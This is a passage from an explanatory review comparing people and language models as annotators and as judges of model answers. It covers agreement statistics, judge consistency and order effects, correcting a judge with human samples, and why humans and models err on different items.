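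Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. When each model used its best prompting method, the number of passes rose to 95, or 47%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. In most of the 71 passes, replacing a person with the model raised agreement.

One image dataset came with independent labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed were also accurate. The average person was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate. Eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

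People and models did not always struggle with the same material. On a dataset about loneliness, people had an alpha of 0.90, the highest of any dataset, but it fell to 0.61 or lower when a model replaced one of them, and no model passed. The items were evidently clear to people but not to models. On ChaosNLI, an entailment dataset, people had an alpha of only 0.28, and replacing one of them with a model left it between 0.23 and 0.32.

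Passing the test is weak evidence of a model's quality when human annotators barely agree, because a poor annotator can't make labels much worse if they are already close to random. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

A model can also pass while misrepresenting a minority. In another simulation, people were split into a larger and a smaller group with different views. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, and models that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. If the smaller group's views matter, researchers can run the test separately within each group. If they don't know who belongs to which group, they can use a stricter version in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much,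 which would hide real differences between people.

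## Models as judges of other models' answers

Grading a model's answer is also annotation, but the answer may be a page of argument or code, and it can be fluent but wrong. Developers need huge numbers of these grades to compare and train their models, so they often use a model as the judge.

A judge can score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. When scoring, it gives each answer a mark, perhaps from 1 to 10, or checks it against a list of criteria. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many models. With one answer from each of 20 models, scoring takes 20 judgments, but comparing every pair of answers takes 190.

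Scoring answers separately and comparing them in pairs can give different impressions of the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times by each method. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, but the same judges usually picked a winner when they compared the two answers directly. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice exaggerates small differences. The scale may also have been too coarse, since the answers averaged above 9 out of 10 and had little room to differ. Single scores had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so an 8 and a 9 from one run each are weak evidence that one answer is better.

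### Recognizing the right answer to a hard problem

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested in *JudgeBench* whether judges can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one when the problem is hard. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which gave 350 pairs in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so style offered few clues about which was correct.

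Each judge saw every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. It got credit only if it chose the correct answer at least once and never chose the incorrect one. Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the original problems:

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Programming: solving | Programming: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
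| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Models that solved more problems also judged more pairs of answers correctly, which suggests that a judge often has to work out the answer itself. For GPT-4o, the match between solving and judging accuracy is partly due to the study's design. The study kept only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently, so its own accuracy on them was likely to be middling.

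Judging was easier than solving in mathematics but harder in programming. A judge may spot a wrong step in a solution it could not have produced itself, whereas a subtle bug is easy to miss in code that looks right. There were only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 programming pairs, but all four models showed the same pattern.

GPT-4o's score of 56.6% is further above chance than Tan and colleagues suggest. They describe it as only slightly better than random guessing, which they take to be 50%, but their scoring rule is stricter than that implies. A judge that guessed afresh for each order of the answers would choose the correct one both times in only 25% of pairs, and a judge that always chose the first answer would score zero. The rule may also explain why PandaLM, a model trained specifically to judge, scored only 13.1%.

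The same rule complicates a comparison with reward models, which score each answer separately. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 40.9% as a pairwise judge. Tan and colleagues take this to suggest that a weak model can learn to judge a stronger one. But swapping two answers cannot change their separate scores, so a reward model that guessed would still get about 50%. Some of the 21-point gap probably comes from this advantage.

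*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the same pairs in March and April 2026. Even with their built-in reasoning switched off or limited, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, which is probably higher than in the original study because this figure counts one verdict per pair instead of two. The best judges therefore rarely err on problems that were hard for GPT-4o in 2024.

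A model may still be a poor judge of its own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, its judging score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. They again chose questions the model sometimes got wrong, so the result does not mean it judges all its own work this badly.

A judge that is given a correct answer for comparison can grade other answers without solving the problem itself. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of models' skill at language teaching, model judges checked answers to 48 tasks against 875 criteria that people had also applied. The judge that best matched the human verdicts, with 91.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.746, had an expert's reference answer.

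### How often a judge repeats its verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, the most widely used test of model judges. The test has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and about 2,400 comparisons between two chatbots' answers. The paper reports that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

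In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) checked how often judges agree with themselves. They ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench and on SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is faithful to an article. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha over the three runs.

| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
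| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. This is a stricter test than comparing two runs. In the other 38.7% of cases, at most one of the three pairs of runs can match, so two runs agreed between 61% and 74% of the time on average. The crowd workers who relabeled items after two weeks repeated 74.2% of their labels, but on other tasks. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks have no data on how often human judges repeat their own verdicts.

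Yagubyan counted how often a judge's verdict in one run differed from its most common verdict on the same pair of answers. The rate averaged 13.6%, and it exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of the pairs. A single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement with that verdict required taking the majority of three runs, and reaching 95% required 11.

If every pair had the same 13.6% chance of an unusual verdict, a majority of three runs would have reached 95% (0.864³ + 3 × 0.864² × 0.136). It took 11 runs because the unusual verdicts were concentrated in certain pairs. On the 14 steadiest pairs, only 2.9% of runs differed from the majority, and three runs were enough for 95%. On the other 15 pairs, 23.6% of runs differed, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, so ordinary comparisons should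 need fewer runs.

Norman and colleagues found much more consistent judges. Across the 17 judges they ran repeatedly, alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with 0.992 and 0.979. This seems to contradict Haldar and Hockenmaier, who measured only 0.563 on MT-Bench for a larger version of Qwen 3.

The settings probably explain most of the difference. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a temperature of 0.6 and a model that reasons before it answers, while Norman and colleagues used a temperature of zero and turned that reasoning off. Results for GPT-4o-mini from two of the studies support this explanation. In Yagubyan's test, 13.3% of the model's runs differed from the majority at a temperature of 1, compared with 2.8% at zero. Norman and colleagues' figure for the same model on MT-Bench, also at zero, works out to 2.5%.

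GPT-4.1-mini was less steady at a temperature of zero, still departing from its usual verdict in 7.9% of runs overall and in half of the runs on one pair of answers. Yagubyan attributes this to small variations in the provider's computing. But the main experiment also shuffled the order of the answers between runs. If this one did too, a judge that always picked the answer in the same position would produce the same 50% split.

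A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that turning off random sampling hurts accuracy, but their results fit better with sampling making little difference to the accuracy of a single verdict. On SummaC, accuracy fell by 0.7 points for Llama 3.1, 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.2 for Qwen 3, no more than it normally varied from run to run.

### Stable verdicts that depend on the order

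A judge can repeat itself almost perfectly and still change its mind when the two answers swap places. In other words, it can have high repeat consistency but low variant consistency. On JudgeBench, two judges with nearly identical repeat consistency reacted very differently to a swap:

| | Qwen 3 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement (alpha) | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| Verdict changes after a swap | 36.7% | 2.2% |
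| Correct, one verdict per pair | 64.5% | 95.6% |
| Correct in both orders (estimate) | 46% | 94% |
| Wrong in both orders (estimate) | 17% | 3% |

The last two rows assume that the judges called no ties and were about equally accurate in either order. When a judge changes its verdict after the order is swapped, one of its two choices is correct. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs, so half of that, or about 18 points of its 64.5% accuracy, came from pairs on which the order decided the verdict. Repeating each comparison in the same order would not have revealed this.

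Most judges were more sensitive to answer order when the comparisons were harder. On average, swapping the two answers changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Four of the 17 judges were less sensitive to order on JudgeBench, including Claude Opus 4.6 (3.8% to 2.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (3.5% to 2.0%). These two can probably solve most JudgeBench problems, so order has little effect on their verdicts there, while many MT-Bench comparisons are matters of taste.

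Norman and colleagues also measure position bias, the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half. They report 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench. But swapping the answers' order changed only 18.9% of its verdicts, so without ties its position bias could be at most half that, about 0.095. Ties may be distorting the measure, which makes the share of changed verdicts easier to trust.

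There is little evidence on whether people are also sensitive to order. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, then rated the same pair in reverse order after a long delay. The paper reports that their ratings were highly stable. However, similarity is symmetric, and order may matter more when people choose the better of two long answers.

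Scoring answers one at a time avoids order effects, but a stable score can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, and Llama 3 8B scored the answers 23 points too high on average. The human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so human disagreement can't explain the gap between the models' scores and theirs. Human agreement this high is unusual in grading, perhaps because a tiny model wrote the answers and many were plainly bad.

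### People judging the same answers

People often disagree about which answer is better, mainly because they disagree about what counts as a tie. According to *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of human judges in the original MT-Bench study agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them.

This difference also affects Norman and colleagues' main warning. On MT-Bench, their judges matched human verdicts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If people's labels divide evenly among the first answer, the second answer and ties, as the paper reports, chance agreement is one third. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77, and a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to only 65% agreement. The rest of the gap probably arises because the percentages leave out the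 comparisons that people called ties, while kappa includes them.

On the same assumption, the 63% agreement between people gives a kappa of about 0.45, which is within the judges' range. The best judges therefore seem to agree with a person about as well as another person does. Haldar and Hockenmaier report slightly lower agreement for older judges. On a subset of MT-Bench with at least two human labels per item, alpha was 0.478 between people, 0.426 between people and Qwen 3, and 0.396 between people and GPT-4.

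Ties also cause much of the disagreement in newer comparisons. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs of answers with an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research proposals, two people gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed 82.0% of the time. But people picked opposite winners in only 10% of cases, not much more than the 6.7% for the two models. Much of the models' higher agreement therefore comes from applying a similar threshold for a tie, which makes them more consistent but doesn't make their choices better.

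Comparing a judge with a human majority can make the judge look better than it is, because a majority is less noisy than one person. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed on the more persuasive argument 56.0% of the time, while the judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time. If each person independently picks the generally preferred argument with probability 0.67, two people will agree about 56% of the time, so it is fairer to compare the judge's 72% with one person's rate of roughly 67%. The judge also did well on the alternative annotator test, but people agreed so little (an alpha of 0.118) that this is weak evidence of the judge's quality.

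### What repeated votes can and cannot fix

Taking the most common verdict over several runs reduces random errors. On SummaC, a majority vote over three runs raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4%, DeepSeek-R1's from 69.8% to 72.3%, and Qwen 3's from 79.4% to 80.6%.

As with people, voting makes systematic errors worse. If a judge picks the better answer in only 40% of runs, a majority of 11 independent runs picks it 25% of the time. Yagubyan's 95% measures how well 11 runs predict the judge's own verdict over 50 runs, and that verdict may be wrong.

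Votes should therefore cover both orders equally. The simplest way is to run each comparison once in each order and keep the verdict only if both runs agree. By the estimates above, Qwen 3 8B would keep its verdict on 63% of JudgeBench pairs and be right on 73% of those, compared with 64.5% for a single verdict. The other 37% of pairs would become ties or go to another judge. Swapping does not remove pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders, which would make up more than a quarter of the verdicts it kept.

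Verdicts can also depend on which model is the judge and how its instructions are worded. Even after 50 votes each, Yagubyan's two judges reached different majority verdicts on seven of the 29 pairs. On three of these, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie while GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 tests. Using a panel of different models can reduce the dependence on any one judge, and trying several prompts can show whether a verdict depends on the wording.

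A judge's good result on one benchmark is also a poor guide to how it will do on another. In Norman and colleagues' ranking by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. Their checklist also includes a chance-corrected measure of agreement, a swap test, and at least three repeated runs.

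### Filtering reasoning before a vote

A vote may work better if a judge first removes the weakest contributions. Sanyal and colleagues, whose experiment found GPT-4 ahead of crowd workers on multi-step inference, tested this as a use for their entailment model. A language model can reason its way to one answer and then give another, or give an answer that its reasoning does not support. Their filter works as follows:

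1. Have a model answer a multiple-choice question 40 times, writing out a chain of reasoning each time.
2. Treat each chain as a premise, and turn the question and the chain's answer into a statement.
3. Use Flan-T5-xxl to score how strongly the premise supports the statement.
4. Keep the five chains with the highest scores and take the most common answer among them.

The table shows average accuracy on three datasets of common-sense and school science questions. The last column uses the version of Flan-T5-xxl that the researchers trained further on entailment.

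| Model writing the chains | Vote of all 40 | Best five, original filter | Best five, trained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 58.6% | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| Codex-001 | 59.6% | 64.4% | 68.7% |
| LaMDA-137B | 67.2% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| ChatGPT | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

The weaker models gained the most, presumably because more of their chains failed to support their answers. ChatGPT had less room to improve, and the filter's extra training added only 0.1 points to ChatGPT's score. Keeping five chains worked better than keeping three, 10, 20 or 30. With too few, one bad chain can decide the vote, and with too many, the filter removes little.

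The method checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, but not whether the reasoning is true. A chain that starts from a false premise and reasons correctly from it can get a high score. The filter also can't help if none of the 40 chains reaches the right answer.

Part of the gain may come from answers the filter learned in training, since its training data included ECQA, a set of explanations for questions from CommonsenseQA, one of the three test datasets. This can't explain the whole gain, because the original filter also helped, and UL2's accuracy on the harder science questions rose from 49.6% to 60.1% with the trained one. Flan-T5-xxl had scored below people and GPT-4 on entailment, so a judge does not have to be the best available model to improve another model's answers.

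### Dividing the work between people and models

If a program can check an answer, as it can for a sum or for code that comes with tests, neither a person nor a model needs to grade it. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench's answer key from such checks. Models are suited to most of the remaining grading because they can compare thousands of pairs of answers, each pair in both orders. People are more useful for writing the criteria, choosing the judge, and checking cases where a mistake is likely or would be serious.

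Researchers can find those cases with little effort by looking for verdicts that change after a swap, split votes, or disagreements between two judges. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers are a poor choice for checking them, because people under time pressure may prefer an answer that is longer or merely sounds plausible. The hurried errors on the watermelon and stadium items fit this argument.

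Experts and crowd workers can also apply different standards. In SummEval, a dataset of news summaries rated by both groups, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that experts agreed well on whether a summary was factually consistent with the article (an alpha of 0.80) but not on whether it was relevant (0.40). Agreement between experts and crowd workers did not exceed 0.25 on any of the four qualities they rated. A model judge that matches crowd workers may therefore be a poor substitute for an expert.

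Researchers can choose a model judge by having experts grade only a sample of the answers. For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, three legal experts graded answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area. *PLawBench* compared three candidate judges' scores with these grades and chose Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, whose scores followed the experts' most closely.

Checking only the suspicious cases would miss errors that the judge makes every time, so people also need to grade a random sample.

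### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A random sample of answers checked by people can also correct the judge's overall result. Suppose a team wants to know what share of a model's answers are acceptable by human standards. A judge can estimate this from thousands of answers but may be too lenient or too strict, while people can check only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines the judge's ratings with the human ones.

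For example, a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People check 500 answers drawn at random from the same source and pass 76% of them, while the judge passes 82% of those 500. The judge is 6 percentage points too lenient on the sample, so the team subtracts 6 points from its overall rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

= 80% + (76% − 82%) = 74%.

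The result is lower than the people's 76% because the answers in the sample seem to have been slightly better than those in the full set. The judge passed 82% of the sample but 80% of all the answers.

The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√(variance of the judge's verdicts / 10,000 + variance of the differences between people and judge / 500).

Suppose the judge passed 45 answers in the sample that people failed, and failed 15 that people passed. The judge and people then disagreed on 12% of the answers, so the variance of the differences is 0.12 − 0.06², or about 0.116. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points and a 95% margin of about 3.1 points. With the 500 human labels alone, the margin would be 3.7 points, and people would have to check about 730 answers to reduce it to 3.1. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore reduce the margin as much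 as about 230 extra human labels would. The judge's uncorrected rate would have a margin of only 0.8 points, but it would probably be about 6 points too high.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge and the people disagreed on 30% of the sample instead of 12%, with the same difference of 6 points overall, the margin would grow to 4.8 points, and the team would do better to ignore the judge. A refinement of the method avoids this by giving the judge a weight w between 0 and 1:

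corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample).

Setting w = 1 gives the first formula, and setting w = 0 uses only the human labels. In the original example, a weight of about 0.7 gives the smallest margin, and the corrected rate is 74.6%.

The sample has to be random. The judge's error rate on answers where its votes split will differ from its error rate elsewhere, so the correction will be wrong if people check only those answers. A team can check hard cases more often if it gives each one proportionally less weight in the calculation. It also needs a separate sample for each model it compares, since a judge may be more lenient toward one model's style than another's. The method corrects the overall rate but not the individual verdicts, so the team still won't know which of the 8,000 answers that passed should have failed.

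## Why people and models fail on different items

In the 2024 entailment experiment, most of the crowd workers accepted that a watermelon halved twice makes six pieces, and GPT-4 rejected a one-step inference about iron oxide. Such errors may have come from overloaded memory, workers hurrying, or the model having no room to reason. Researchers have tested some of these explanations, but others are still guesses.

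### Working memory

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, such as a phone number they are about to dial. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed many experiments and put the capacity of working memory at about four chunks on average, below the traditional figure of seven. A chunk is anything a person remembers as one unit, so "FBI" is one chunk for most Americans and three for someone who has never heard of it. The limit appears only when people can't rehearse the material or combine it into bigger chunks. In a later experiment, described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people were prevented from rehearsing silently and recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or familiar word pairs.

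Sanyal and colleagues cite Cowan's estimate to explain why the workers fell behind GPT-4 on multi-step inferences, but they did not test this explanation, and it fits their experiment poorly. Cowan's limit applies to what people can keep in mind without looking, and the workers could reread both the premise and the claim on the screen. The items also required few facts. The researchers counted three for the item about the stadium's capacity, which should fit within Cowan's limit of four chunks.

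Rereading does not remove the limit entirely, because some problems require people to consider several things at once. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) tested this with graphs of interacting variables. For example, the effect of a fertilizer may depend on the soil, and how much the soil matters may depend on the rainfall. Nobody can understand such a pattern by looking at only two variables at a time. The participants, 30 academics according to the University of Queensland (2005), had to complete written descriptions of the graphs in front of them. With four variables, they were slower and less accurate than with three, and some made comments like "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". With five, they did no better than chance.

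Memory can therefore limit reasoning even when people can still see the material. But the watermelon item is very different from a four-way interaction because a person can work through it in steps, halving the fruit, counting the pieces, and halving them again.

*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reason worse when their working memory is occupied. Sixty people took a difficult pattern-completion test while doing one of four extra tasks, each of which occupied a different part of working memory. Occupying the part that directs attention lowered their scores and explained 15% of the variation in them. The same extra tasks explained 40% of the variation in tests of working memory. If the tasks affected reasoning only through working memory, these figures would imply a correlation of about 0.61 between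 working memory and reasoning (the square root of 0.15/0.40), which is within the range of 0.48 to 0.85 from earlier reviews. Working memory is therefore an experimentally tested cause of reasoning errors, but only one of several.

Limited memory and haste may also combine to cause errors. A person with a limited memory has to go back to the text to check a detail, and a hurried worker may not bother. This seems to explain the 2024 errors better than memory alone does, but it is a conjecture.

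### Attention, fatigue and effort

People can know how to solve an item and still get it wrong because their attention lapses, they are tired, or they aren't trying very hard. These causes should produce different patterns of errors. Lapses should affect easy and hard items alike. Fatigue should lower accuracy toward the end of a session. Low effort should lower accuracy most on long items, and the effect should shrink when workers earn more for correct answers.

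The 2024 experiment can't show whether the workers' mistakes came from haste. Sanyal and colleagues paid every worker at the same rate, so there is no better-paid group for comparison. Their screening should have removed the most careless workers, but people may try harder on trial questions than on the hundreds that follow. The main evidence for haste is that the workers missed items almost any adult could solve.

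Lapses of attention alone poorly explain how often people change their labels. German speakers who labeled comments as hateful or not gave the same label on a second pass 74.5% of the time. For lapses alone to produce that rate, they would have had to know their answer to every comment but guess on 30% of them. They would then have given their usual answer 85% of the time, and two passes would have matched with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. But all of them had passed every attention check. They also changed their labels more often on comments that other people disagreed about, while lapses should affect all comments equally. Much of their inconsistency probably came from real uncertainty.

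Low effort does not explain every human error. On the Wason card task, people who took longer did better on realistic rules, but a bonus for correct answers made no significant difference. In their review of earlier work, Hagemann and colleagues mention effort as a possible confound. Somebody who doesn't try will score badly on both memory and reasoning tests, which makes the two look more closely related than they are.

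### Letters and tokens

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. A common word such as "data" may become a single number, which does not show that the word contains two a's. The model has to learn each token's spelling during training, for example from texts that spell words out. People see the letters directly, so items about spelling may be easy for people and hard for models.

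*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared models with human players on 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and the player lists words of at least four letters that use only those seven and include a particular one. The models were versions of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, run in 39 configurations, and the human results came from 10,000 players per puzzle. On average, 91% of players found "data", but the models found it only 6% of the time. The models did about as badly on "papa", "momma" and "illicit", which more than 80% of players found.

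These figures exaggerate the contrast. Thirty of the 39 configurations used Qwen3, and the best of them found 23% of all the words. Even if every Qwen3 configuration had matched that result and the other nine had matched GPT-5-mini's best of 68%, the models would still have missed a typical word 66% of the time. The players could also use hints, including a list of the two-letter beginnings of words.

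Still, the models do seem to have trouble finding "data". It was an answer in five puzzles, so the 39 configurations had 195 chances to find it and did so about 12 times. Even if all 12 successes came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, those models missed it on 33 of their 45 chances, or 73%.

It is less clear whether tokenization causes such misses. No model's final list contained a word with a letter outside the seven, so the models could evidently check spelling and mainly had trouble thinking of the words. Tuck and Verma also found that, among the Qwen3 models, which share a tokenizer, the number of tokens in a word did not help predict misses once they had accounted for the number of letters. This is good evidence that being split into more tokens is not what makes longer words harder for those models. But a word like "data" could still be hard because a single token hides all its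 letters.

Tuck and Verma suggest instead that models favor words with typical letter patterns and overlook words with doubled or repeated letters when no sentence precedes them. They present this as a hypothesis, which their experiment did not test.

### Familiar problems and irrelevant details

A model has usually seen many problems like the one in its prompt, so it can often solve the problem by recognizing its type. This approach fails when a problem looks familiar but needs a different solution. The most direct test of this explanation so far is the experiment with Gemma 4 12B. Switching off the components that responded to irrelevant content made the model's answers much less like people's. Another way to test the explanation is to add irrelevant content to a problem.

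For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with one correct answer, and a second version of each with a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, with and without a request to explain. The red herrings lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with them.

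In a separate conversation, each model had rated how hard the original problems looked, from 1 to 10. The damage was greatest where the rating was lowest:

| Model's own rating | Correct without red herring | Correct with red herring | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 26% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 21% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 17% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 16% |

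Adding a red herring lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems that models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because models had failed every attempt without the red herring on 42% of the hardest-rated problems, compared with 14% of the easiest-rated ones, so their accuracy on those problems could not fall further. As a share of the answers that were correct without the red herring, the losses were 26% on the easiest-rated problems and 16% on the hardest-rated. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model had solved less than half the time, the relationship between rated difficulty and lost accuracy was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that red herrings cause errors, but weaker evidence that they do the most harm on problems that models rate as easy.

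No version included a harmless passage of the same length as the red herring, so the extra text itself may have caused some of the drop in performance. This probably matters little, since the typical red herring added 37 words to a 226-word problem.

When models were asked to explain their answers, the red herring lowered the share with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. But the final answer followed from the model's reasoning almost as often (84.6%, down from 85.9%), which suggests that the models mostly reasoned coherently from a wrong starting point. Akimitsu argues that the red herring leads a model to misjudge what kind of economic situation it is dealing with. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show what happens inside the model.

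The experiment tested only models, so it can't show whether the same passages would mislead economics students. Irrelevant content does sway people in other tasks, as when they accept an invalid syllogism because its conclusion sounds true.

### Pictures

Visual mistakes made up most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. The models may lose details before they begin to reason. A typical model cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. If these numbers do not capture exactly where an arrow points, the model cannot recover the direction by thinking longer. This would explain why extra reasoning effort helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less on vision tasks than on mathematics. A proper test would give the model the same scene as a picture and as an accurate written description.

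### Why identical prompts can give different answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the cause to rounding.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The probabilities of the next token therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. This usually makes no difference, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied.

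Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were the same. The explanation that batch size causes the differences is therefore well tested, at least for that model. The fix also makes models slower, increasing the time from 26 to 42 seconds in a speed test with a smaller model.

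A model that answers with one word will vary between runs only if it is almost undecided between two labels, while one that writes out its reasoning can start to vary at any token. The economics models also ran at a temperature of zero, but their answers still changed about 0.65 times on average over five attempts.

### Systematic and random error

Voting can fix some of these errors but not others. To see which, it helps to divide errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. Take a yes/no item that an annotator gets right with probability p, and score a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. The average score is p, which falls short of a perfect score by 1 − p. This shortfall is the bias. The variance measures how much individual answers scatter around the average, and equals p(1 − p). Together they give the error rate:

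error = bias² + variance = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

The table shows how the error divides for different values of p, and how this changes if the annotator answers five times and we take the majority answer.

| Chance of a right answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error after a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
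| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging the scores of several independent attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. For an item that an annotator gets right 60% of the time, five attempts reduce the variance from 0.24 to about 0.05, but the expected average score stays at 0.6. A majority vote turns the attempts into a single answer, so with enough attempts, the remaining errors are on items that the annotator gets wrong more often than right.

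Two annotators with the same accuracy can benefit differently from voting, where each answers an item several times and the majority answer is used. An annotator with a 90% chance of getting each item right on every attempt reaches 99% accuracy with five attempts, but one that always gets the same 90% of items right stays at 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam were close to the second case, so voting would have raised its accuracy little.

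### Longer reasoning and random error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random. They collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, on tasks including science questions and programming. They split the error into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is random. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated both from the probabilities of the options. They then divided the variance by the total error, so 0 means every error is systematic and 1 means every error is random.

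The random share was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. These questions were also harder, so the researchers compared each model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a clearly higher random share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

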